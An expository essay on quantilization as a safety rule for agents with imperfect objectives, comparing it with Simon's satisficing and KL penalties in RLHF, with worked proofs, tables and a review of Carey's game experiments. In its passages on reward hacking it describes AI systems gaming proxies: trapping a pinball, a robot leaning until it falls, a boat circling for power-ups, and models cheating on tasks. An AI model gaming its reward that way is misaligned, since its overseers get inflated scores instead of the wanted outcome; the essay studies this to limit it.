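# Quantilization compared with satisficing and KL-regularized control

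## Acting on an imperfect measure of what is wanted

Quantilization is a rule for choosing actions when the available measure of success leaves something out. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, ranks its possible actions by that measure and picks at random from the top fraction, weighting each action by how often a trusted source, such as a competent person, would take it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted the idea online in September 2015 and presented a paper on it at an AAAI-16 conference workshop. GreaterWrong's online reference entry *Quantilization* describes it as more a theoretical tool than a design ready to build.

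Two older bodies of work contain similar advice. The economist Herbert Simon held that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning they take an option that is good enough and stop looking. Engineers and machine-learning researchers penalize a system for straying from some reference way of behaving, and developers of language models now do this routinely. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. In all three approaches, an agent deliberately stops short of full optimization. If they are equivalent, the safety claim for quantilization, a bound on expected harm relative to the trusted source, may be an old result under a new name. Otherwise, they should differ in what they guarantee when the measure of success is wrong.

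### Good scores and market crashes

Taylor's example is a program tasked with making money on the stock market. The program maximizes expected profit, which doesn't account for whether its trades set off a crash. Real trading software has had the same gap. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, one large trader was selling stock-index futures through an algorithm that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume rises in a panic, so the rule called for faster selling as the market fell. That algorithm followed a fixed instruction, but an agent that searches for profitable strategies could find such gaps by itself.

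A bad strategy can score well for years. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, using real prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500 share index. It collects a premium, and in return must pay out if the index drops more than about 7% by a set date. In most months the index doesn't fall that far, and the fund keeps the premium. Over the eight years it returned 2,721%, against 367% for the index, and lost money in 6 of the 96 months, against 36 for the index. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard score that divides the average return above the riskless rate by the volatility, was 1.94, against 0.98. But the fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and another 16.2% in September. As Lo points out, losses from this strategy are rare and extreme. A score based on averages and standard deviations barely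 reflects them, so an optimizer seeking the highest Sharpe ratio in those years would have favored this strategy over holding the index.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

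*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, separates four ways that optimizing an imperfect score can fail to achieve the goal. A top score may be partly luck, so selecting for the score also selects for luck. The link between score and goal may not be causal, in which case raising the score does nothing for the goal. Other agents may be gaming the score. The fourth mechanism, called extremal, matters most for quantilization. A correlation between score and goal that holds over the ordinary range of actions fails for the extreme actions that a maximizer picks.

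Building on the extremal case, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, but that may diverge from it without limit where the base policy rarely goes. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed because the two go together in ordinary human driving. Training hard on speed broke the correlation and left commutes longer than under the base policy.

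Machine-learning researchers call this outcome reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) traces it from a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. It finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less often than their predecessors. But less frequent cheating doesn't necessarily mean less expected harm, which also depends on how bad the remaining cases are.

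### Hidden cost and the base distribution

The proxy utility U(a) is the score the agent assigns to an action a. The action's true worth is U(a) − c(a), where the hidden cost c(a) is the amount by which the score overstates that worth. Nobody has a formula for c, since a designer who had one would correct the score by subtracting it. The hidden cost is never negative. If the score understates an action's worth, c is zero and U − c is also an underestimate, which errs on the safe side.

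*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction with two switches. Letting both trains run straight is worth 0.9. Diverting only one causes a delay and is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train is diverted. Diverting both causes a collision and is worth 0. If a proxy gives the first three settings their correct values but gives the collision a value of 1, its hidden cost is 0 for the first three and 1 for the collision. A maximizer picks the collision because it has the highest proxy value.

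Designers may have evidence about the average of c even if they don't know its value for any particular action. After thirty years of running trains through the junction, a railway's managers know roughly how much damage its dispatchers do per decision, even if no one there could list every harmful setting. The base distribution γ gives each action the probability that the trusted source would take it, and the mean hidden cost under γ is k = Σ γ(a)c(a). If dispatchers divert both trains once in 10,000 decisions, k is 0.0001, whereas the maximizer incurs a cost of 1 on every decision.

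Trusting γ is a much weaker assumption than trusting particular actions. *Embedded Agency* compares γ to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected it, but picking by a criterion that happens to favour rotten apples may well turn up the rotten one.

### How far a policy strays

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. If there is only one situation, a policy π is just a probability distribution over actions, so it can be compared with γ. For example, a trading desk might have three options. The γ column shows how often human traders choose each one, and the π column shows how often an automated agent does.

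| Action | γ | π | Density ratio π/γ | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Pick individual shares | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sell put options | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.386 |

The density ratio is how many times as likely an action is under the agent's policy as under the base distribution. It matters because it also multiplies the action's contribution to expected cost. If selling puts has a hidden cost of 1 and the other two options have none, the human traders incur an average cost of 0.1 and the agent incurs 0.4, four times as much.

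KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratios in the table, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. Here that is 0.3 × (−0.693) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.347 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under γ. It does not meet the mathematical definition of a distance, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, though people often call it one. One reason is that the order of the distributions matters, so swapping γ and π in the same table gives 0.277 nats.

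Entropy measures how spread out a single policy is and is defined without a base distribution, as the average of −ln π(a) under π. The agent's entropy is 1.089 nats, and the human traders' is 0.898 because they concentrate more on the index fund. The maximum for three actions is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, reached when all three are equally likely. When γ is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence from γ equals ln n minus the entropy of π, so minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing entropy. Relative to the human traders' γ, an agent that always sells puts has zero entropy, a density ratio of 10 on that action and a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

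### Rewards, and learning them from people

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. When there is only one decision, expected reward serves as U.

No one can write down the reward for a task like answering questions well, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives one from people's judgements. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), developers commonly collect human choices between pairs of alternatives, fit a neural network that predicts those choices, and infer a reward function from it. They then train the language model to increase that reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from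 a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. Lambert reports that this penalty is the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026, and lists signs that optimization has gone "off the rails": repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that arrives at wildly wrong answers.

As with the trading desk, the learned reward is a proxy utility and the reference policy is a base distribution. The failure is again the extremal one. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data the reward was learned from, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

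### A maximizer on the unit interval

All three rules can be worked out exactly in a small example. The actions are the points x between 0 and 1. The base distribution γ is uniform, the proxy utility is U(x) = x, and the mean hidden cost k is 0.001. A random draw from γ scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.499 after subtracting the hidden cost.

The value x can be read as a rank, so the action at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the trusted source would do. Assuming a uniform γ loses little generality, because relabelling the actions of any problem by rank makes γ uniform, barring ties. Assuming that the score rises linearly with x is the more substantial simplification. Since γ has density 1 everywhere, the density ratio at x equals the agent's density there.

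A maximizer always plays x = 1. The only constraint on c is that its average over the interval is 0.001, and a single point has no width, so c(1) can be any number without changing the average. The same problem arises with a narrow band at the top of the interval. A band one millionth wide with a hidden cost of 1,000 contributes exactly 0.001 to k, and so does a band one billionth wide with a hidden cost of a million. The maximizer gets a score of 1 in both cases, but its true utility is −999 in the first and −999,999 in the second, while the evidence about γ looks the same. With a finite list of actions, c(a) cannot exceed k/γ(a), but this bound is too high to be useful for actions that the trusted source almost never takes.

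Cross and colleagues prove that one natural way of testing a score before relying on it cannot rule out such spikes. In their continuous model, the states of the world are points in [0,1]ⁿ, and a proxy passes the test if the probability that it differs from the true value by more than a tolerance α is below β. For any continuous true value function, and however small α and β are, some proxy passes the test but has its maximum at the state with the lowest true value. This proxy is the true function with a spike added at its lowest point, thin enough that sampling almost never lands on it.

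This proves that bad proxies exist but does not estimate how often training produces one. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked function is not natural, and that calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over proxies, which their model lacks. Similarly, nothing implies that the hidden cost at x = 1 exists, but if it does, knowing U, γ and k does not protect a maximizer from it.

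Sampling actions at random from γ is safe but nearly useless. Marklund and colleagues find the same contrast in a different model, where simple or random behaviour does no great harm and catastrophe comes from competently pursuing a slightly wrong objective. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. On the unit interval, the corresponding middle ground consists of policies that favour actions near 1 without putting all their probability on 1. There are infinitely many such policies, and they differ in how much probability they put on the small interval closest to 1, where γ offers the least evidence about the cost.

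## Quantilization and its bound on expected loss

For a chosen fraction q, a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and within that limit it favours high-scoring actions as strongly as it can. Taylor proved that its expected loss, which the score does not measure, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

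### The rule

A q-quantilizer sorts the actions from highest to lowest proxy utility and adds up their base probabilities γ(a) in that order until the total reaches q. Every action above this cutoff gets probability γ(a)/q, and every action below it gets zero.

On a finite list the total rarely lands exactly on q, so the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. If several actions tie there, they share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities. Let G be the total base probability of the actions that score strictly higher than a, and T the base probability of a together with any actions tied with it. The quantilizer's policy P is then:

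- P(a) = γ(a)/q if G + T ≤ q
- P(a) = 0 if G ≥ q
- P(a) = (γ(a)/T) × (q − G)/q otherwise

Suppose the trading desk's score ranks selling puts (base probability 0.1) first, picking shares (0.3) second and holding the index fund (0.6) last. Selling puts fills half of the top 0.2, so a 0.2-quantilizer sells puts with probability 0.5. It picks shares with probability 0.5 and never holds the index fund. If the score rated shares and the index fund equally, they would split the remaining 0.5 in proportion to their base probabilities, which gives 1/6 to shares and 1/3 to the fund.

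The fraction q is a share of base probability, not of the number of actions. A reader of *Explained Simply*, a 2023 introduction to quantilizers, asked whether a superintelligence could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. This would work only if the agent could change the base distribution γ. If the traders sell puts 10% of the time, listing a thousand ways of selling puts only divides that 10% among them.

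At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole list and so imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero base probability. On a short list, it reaches this limit before q reaches 0. At the trading desk, for example, any quantilizer with q of 0.1 or less always sells puts. On the unit interval, a 0.1-quantilizer draws uniformly from the points between 0.9 and 1, so its expected U is 0.95, compared with 1 for the maximizer.

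### The cost bound

The definition ensures that P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Above the cutoff the two sides are equal, and below it P(a) is zero. At the cutoff, the tied actions' total base probability T is greater than the remaining q − G, so (q − G)/T is less than 1 and P(a) is below γ(a)/q.

Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

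Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = k/q.

According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. On the unit interval, where k is 0.001, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 0.01, so its expected true utility is at least 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

The narrow spikes that caused the maximizer to fail do little damage here. If the top billionth of the interval has a hidden cost of a million, the 0.1-quantilizer lands there once in a hundred million decisions, and its expected loss is 0.01. The proof requires only that the average hidden cost be finite. A comment under Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), an essay on building quantilizers from language models, adds an unnecessary condition, an upper limit on each action's hidden cost.

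A quantilizer limits how often it takes a harmful action, but not how severe the harm is. MIRI's example is a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If the people whose decisions γ models would do this once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer might do it once in ten million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many decisions the system makes and how bad one such decision is.

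No one can tighten the bound without knowing more about c. If every action between 0.9 and 1 has a hidden loss of 0.01 and the others have none, the average loss under γ is 0.001 and the 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss is exactly 0.01, which equals the bound.

### Why no other rule scores higher

Many policies keep expected cost down, and imitation does so better than any quantilizer. Taylor's stronger result concerns the best score achievable at a given level of protection. It uses what Taylor calls the conservative cost constraint, which requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the expected cost under γ for every non-negative cost function c. The constraint covers every such function because the designers don't know which one is the true cost function.

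This requirement is equivalent to a density cap of 1/q. If the cost function is 1 at an action a* and 0 elsewhere, the agent's expected cost is P(a*) and the base distribution's is γ(a*), so the constraint becomes P(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so an action with zero base probability must have zero probability under P. Conversely, any policy that obeys the cap satisfies the constraint, by the same multiplication and addition as before.

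The remaining problem is to maximize expected U when each action a has a ration of γ(a)/q. The solution is to use up the rations of the best actions first, which is what a quantilizer does. For a proof, let Q be the quantilizer's policy, P any other policy that obeys the cap, and M the proxy utility at the cutoff. Both policies add up to 1, so subtracting the constant M from every score doesn't change the difference between their expected scores:

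E_Q[U] − E_P[U] = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) (U(a) − M).

No term in this sum is negative. Where U(a) is above M, the quantilizer gives a the most probability it is allowed, so Q(a) − P(a) is at least zero, and so is the product. Where U(a) is below M, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive and their product is at least zero. Where U(a) equals M, the term is zero. The quantilizer's expected score is therefore at least as high as P's.

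The theorem implies that, under the conservative cost constraint, leaving out the highest scores does not improve on the quantilizer. A commenter on *Explained Simply* suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead, in case the highest scores are the most suspect. On the unit interval, this policy has a density of 10 over its range, so its cost bound is the same 0.01, but its expected U falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Cutting off the top makes sense only with evidence that hidden costs are concentrated there, which the constraint does not assume.

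Another commenter there considers Taylor's optimality theorem more important than the idea of keeping a policy close to a safe one, which language model developers already do with the KL penalty. That seems right, because the bound on expected loss follows in one line from capping the density ratio, and many other policies satisfy it.

### An adversary who picks the true utility

Taylor later derived the quantilizer in a second way, as the best policy against an adversary. The agent has the score U and knows that the absolute difference between U and the true utility V, averaged over γ, is at most k. After the agent announces a policy, the adversary chooses the V within that limit that makes the policy do worst.

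The adversary never sets V above U, because that would use up part of the allowed error and help the agent. So V is U − c, where c is the hidden cost, which is non-negative and has an average of at most k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is 1/q, the damage is k/q. The agent should therefore maximize its expected U minus k times its highest density ratio. For any given highest ratio, the best policy is a quantilizer.

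This reading also provides a way of choosing q. On the unit interval, a q-quantilizer has an expected U of 1 − q/2, so it guarantees a true utility of 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.001:

| q | Expected U | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
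| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | −0.0005 |

The best choice is q = √(2k), which is about 0.045 when k is 0.001. Lowering q from there to 0.001 raises the score by about 0.02 but adds almost 1 to the possible loss. If k is 0.5 or more, the agent's best choice is imitation, which still can't guarantee a payoff above zero. In Taylor's version of the game, the agent can decline to act and receive zero, and it should do so when k is that large.

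The weak point is the designer's estimate of k. A designer who thinks k is 0.001 when it is really 0.01 would choose q = 0.045 and could lose 0.22 instead of 0.022.

The agent in this game randomizes because, on a continuous interval, always playing one point would give it an infinite density ratio there, and the adversary could make it lose any amount. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Programmers shuffle the list first so that nobody can deliberately supply a slow one. Randomizing helps the agent because reward errors tend to occur exactly where a maximizer goes. It would gain nothing if the errors fell at random.

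Everitt and colleagues study agents whose reward readings are false in some situations. For example, a household robot might get a perfect reading whenever it stands in the shower and short-circuits its sensor. Their quantilizing agent visits every situation, then picks one at random among those with readings above a threshold and stays there. The analysis assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any situation, and that high true rewards are common. If at most 0.1% of situations give false readings, a threshold of about 0.97 keeps the average shortfall from the best possible reward to about 0.06 per step. At least 3% of situations have readings above that threshold, so at most about one in thirty of those readings can be false. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize the reading can lose nearly all the reward they could have earned.

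How well randomizing limits the loss depends on what the agent randomizes over. In another of their examples, a single action leads to a state whose observed and true rewards are both almost 1, and a great many actions lead to a corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. An agent that randomizes over actions ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time, even if it weights the actions by observed reward. Randomizing over the two states instead cuts the loss in half. In Taylor's setting, the base distribution γ determines how the randomness is spread over actions, so a γ that is uniform over whatever actions happen to be listed offers little protection.

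### When the score can also be too low

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens to these guarantees when the score can err in both directions. In Carey's "robust reward problem", an action's true utility is U(a) + I(a), where the implicit reward I covers everything the score leaves out, good or bad. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, which are "k-adequate" if their average I is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will still do them when demonstrating. A strategy's guarantee is its expected true utility under the worst I that satisfies this condition.

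If I is never positive, then −I is a hidden cost and Taylor's results apply directly. If an action can be better than its score by up to b, then b − I(a) is never negative and averages at most k + b under γ, so the cost bound applies to it instead. It follows that a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected U minus the sum of k/q and b(1 − q)/q. For q = 0.1, that sum is 10k + 9b.

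With k = 0.001 and b = 0.1 on the unit interval, that second term lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee from 0.94 to 0.04. In the worst case, each action in the top tenth has a hidden loss of 0.91, but every other action has a hidden benefit of 0.1, which keeps the human average at −0.001. Carey proves that a quantilizer is still the best strategy as long as b is finite, but it should be milder, with a larger q. Here q = 0.45 is best and guarantees 0.65.

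The answer changes if no action can be worse than its score by more than b, but benefits have no limit. A maximizer then guarantees the highest available U minus b, and imitation guarantees the average U under γ, minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these. (As printed, Carey's theorem limits every strategy to the smaller, but the proof supports only the larger limit.) A quantilizer can lose the full b on its top fraction, just as a maximizer can, and gets a lower score.

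If hidden losses and hidden benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation of γ has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than γ does and some other action less often. Suppose the overused action has a large hidden loss and the underused one has a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel under γ. The demonstrations are still adequate, but the policy's expected utility can be arbitrarily low.

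For the unit interval, again with k = 0.001, the guarantees are:

| Limits on the implicit reward I | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0.499 | 0.94 | none |
| Never above 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.04 | none |
| Never below −0.02 | 0.499 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| None | 0.499 | none | none |

The last row seems to contradict Taylor's game, where the quantilizer kept its guarantee even though the adversary could set the true utility above the score. But Taylor's designers know a limit on the average size of the errors, so a benefit in one place can't offset a loss in another, while Carey's know a limit on the net average, in which benefits and losses cancel.

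To use Taylor's bound in practice, a trading desk's managers would need the average loss on decisions that turned out worse than their score, with no credit for those that turned out better. The desk's annual accounts give a net figure, which can look good even when that average loss is large. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

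### Three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified video-game and physics tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills has to reach the finish as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, a known trick for collecting points is to trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers. The proxy is the game's score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped there.

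The base distributions were recordings of people playing: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. (Carey's breakdown of the Hopper recordings by player adds up to 3,735.) To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, with values from 0.5 down to 0.01, and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

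All three optimizers got high proxy rewards but low true rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. But since Carey chose proxies that are easy to exploit, almost any agent that stays close to human play should have beaten the optimizers too.

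Imitation was harder to beat. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it, while quantilizers with larger q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory would suggest nearly the reverse, because the guarantee requires that the implicit reward is never positive, which is true only in Video Pinball.

The Video Pinball result probably reflects how the networks copied human play more than it reflects the theorem. The guarantee is for the exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximate it from a limited sample, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy reward rose as q fell, as it should for a working quantilizer. In Video Pinball it showed no clear trend, so those networks had not learned to play like the better recordings. The Hopper result depends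 on the proxy being informative, because leaning forward was correlated with moving well among the human players.

### What a quantilizer costs to run

The simplest way to run a quantilizer is to draw actions from the base distribution and discard those that score too low. A commenter on *Explained Simply* describes training a model to imitate people, using a batch of samples to estimate the minimum score for the top fraction q, and then sampling until an action reaches that score. The last step takes 1/q draws on average.

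Drawing N actions and taking the best is even easier, and almost as good. It also has a density cap of N, because an action must be among the N draws to be the best of them, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability on a single draw. The same bound on expected loss therefore applies with N in place of 1/q, but the expected score is lower, as the optimality theorem requires. On the unit interval, the best of ten draws scores 0.909 on average, against 0.95 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

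*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilization is a poor way to improve on a model's outputs. Halving q doubles the number of draws and adds one bit of selection, so a thousand draws give about ten bits and a million give about twenty. If people almost never solve a task, such as an open problem in quantum chemistry, a quantilizer needs a tiny q to have a chance of solving it, which makes the bound on expected loss very loose. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to train a larger model for longer. A commenter objects that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from.

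When Taylor first posted the idea, one reader raised the same worry. The reader doubted that any practical algorithm could find a policy that is safe against every cost function, or that anyone could train such a system without access to the true objective. Taylor answered that sampling is enough if q is not too small. The reader had in mind the case where q is so small that 1/q draws are too many, and the AI has to search for good actions directly.

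For that case the reader proposed requiring the policy to be safe only against cost functions that a machine can learn efficiently, rather than all of them. Developers could then train the cost function and the quantilizer against each other. Taylor suggested a variant with no explicit cost function, in which one system proposes actions and another bets on whether each action came from the AI or from the base distribution. If the bettor risks ten units to win one, it makes money on exactly those actions that are more than ten times as likely under the AI's policy as under γ. Training the AI to make such bets unprofitable therefore pushes it towards a density cap of 10. The reader replied that this, too, protects only against learnable costs, because a bettor can't exploit a difference that it can't detect.

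Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gets a practical algorithm from a different restriction. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. The unknown cost is a penalty added to those rewards, so total harm is a sum over steps. Under that assumption, Kosoy shows that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, as it does for ordinary optimization. The model does not cover harm that arises only from a particular combination of steps.

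One commenter on *Explained Simply* thinks it shouldn't be hard to make a quantilizer from a language model now, but expects it to perform too poorly to be useful. An author at Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Both can be right, because filtering a model's samples is easy, but no one has shown how to train a model that searches for good actions and provably stays within the cap.

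## Simon's satisficing and how quantilization differs from it

Herbert Simon's satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first whose score reaches a set threshold. It is a q-quantilizer if the options are drawn at random from a trusted distribution and only the top fraction q of that distribution reaches the threshold. Simon required neither condition because he was working on a different problem.

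### The first acceptable offer

The economic theory of Simon's day described an agent who knows every option, foresees the consequences, ranks them all consistently and works out which is best. Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people do such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory of choice for creatures with limited information and computing power. In a 1956 paper, he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimize.

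In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer that reaches $15,000, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The threshold reduces the whole scale of prices to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

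A two-valued scale saves a great deal of work. Instead of grading every position, a chess player can recognize the clearly won ones and look for a move that leads to one whatever the opponent replies. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations of sixteen moves, eight for each side, and he had to examine fewer than 100. The method also works for goals that have no common unit. Someone comparing jobs can set one level for salary and another for climate, and accept a job that meets both, without deciding how much salary a warm winter is worth.

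Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends and leaves few acceptable options. Persistent searchers may search more widely before lowering their aspirations.

Simon left open the order in which a searcher examines options. In the house sale, buyers determine the order. But when a chess player has several moves that force mate, he wrote, "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined", so we cannot predict which move the player will choose. This hardly mattered for his purposes, since any forced mate wins the game, but a quantilizer's safety comes from the order.

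Simon's agent usually has the right objective. Simon supposes that it may know in advance how much each outcome is worth but not which outcome an action will lead to. Nothing in the house sale corresponds to the hidden cost c. An offer of $25,000 really is better than one of $16,000, and the seller accepts $16,000 only because the better offer hasn't come. Taylor's stock-trading program, by contrast, could examine every strategy without effort and still cause a crash, because its score doesn't account for crashes.

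### Satisficing and the cost of searching

Many economists think optimization can fully explain satisficing. Searching takes time and money, so an optimizing agent that accounts for both will also stop before it has seen every option.

Simon's appendix shows that an optimizer can also use an acceptance price. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. That policy yields $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below $16,250. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect from waiting. Because the optimizer has an acceptance price, an observer could mistake it for a satisficer.

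Simon replied that this calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all later offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, develops the same reply. An optimizer that accounts for the resources used in searching stops when the expected gain from looking further is worth less than the resources it would take. It therefore needs to know the probability of finding something better, how valuable the find would be, and what resources the search would use. A satisficer only has to compare the current option with a threshold. Both may choose the same option, but since they use different information, Schmidtz concludes that neither rule reduces to the other. Working out the best time to stop comparing toothpastes also takes research, and that research may take more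 effort than a better toothpaste is worth.

Schmidtz concedes that settling for a good enough toothpaste can be part of making one's life as a whole go as well as possible. *We Are Optimizers* builds on this concession. A genuine satisficer would stop searching even if the time saved had no other use, and the article finds the arguments for the rationality of this unconvincing. Tucker (2017) draws a related distinction between a satisficer, who doesn't want more than enough, and a "motivated submaximizer", who does want more but gives it up for the sake of something else, such as not violating another person's rights. The designers of a quantilizer are motivated submaximizers, since they would like a higher score but forgo it because of what the highest-scoring actions might do.

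Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, trace part of the disagreement over satisficing to two kinds of problem. When an agent can list all the options and outcomes and knows the probabilities, optimization is the standard, and satisficing typically falls short of it. In other problems, nobody can find the optimum because the options and outcomes can't all be listed or the calculation is too long for any machine, and satisficing can then beat more complex strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the disagreement to different views of what a theory of choice is for. Mainstream theory turned from how people reason to what they choose, but Simon thought their reasoning was what needed explaining.

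The objection also has a formal version. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, give the agent a threshold to reach and prove that the resulting problems are equivalent to standard ones in which the agent maximizes. For a single choice, let V be 1 for every action that reaches the threshold and 0 for the rest. Any satisficer then maximizes V.

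So the objection is largely right about behaviour in well-defined problems, and the reply is right about the knowledge an agent needs. This dispute doesn't affect a bound on expected loss, which depends only on how often the agent takes each action, not on why it stopped looking. V doesn't determine those frequencies, because it is 1 for every acceptable action, including the most dangerous.

### A set of acceptable actions, or a way of finding one

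In its announcement, MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, which it defines as "selecting actions that achieve some minimal threshold of expected utility". This definition determines which actions are acceptable but not how to choose among them. On the unit interval, with a threshold of 0.9, the acceptable actions are the points from 0.9 to 1. An agent that draws uniformly from them is a satisficer, and so is an agent that always plays x = 1. The first is the 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected loss is at most 0.01, while the second has no limit on its expected loss. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help, because x = 1 is still acceptable. Satisficing in this sense doesn't limit hidden losses, and every maximizer is a satisficer whenever the threshold is attainable.

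Simon's version of satisficing is a search procedure, and it is much closer to quantilization. Suppose a searcher draws actions from the base distribution γ and takes the first acceptable one, meaning the first that scores at least t. Let p be the total base probability of the acceptable actions. To take an acceptable action a on draw n, the searcher must reject the first n − 1 draws and then draw a, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹γ(a). Summing over all n gives γ(a)/p. Now let t be the (1 − q) quantile of the scores under γ, the score that only the top fraction q reaches. If no actions tie, p equals q, so each acceptable action has probability γ(a)/q and every other action has probability zero, which is the definition of a q-quantilizer.

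The match also holds if the searcher never looks at the same option twice. Skipping options already rejected removes no acceptable ones, so the probability that the first acceptable option found is a remains proportional to γ(a).

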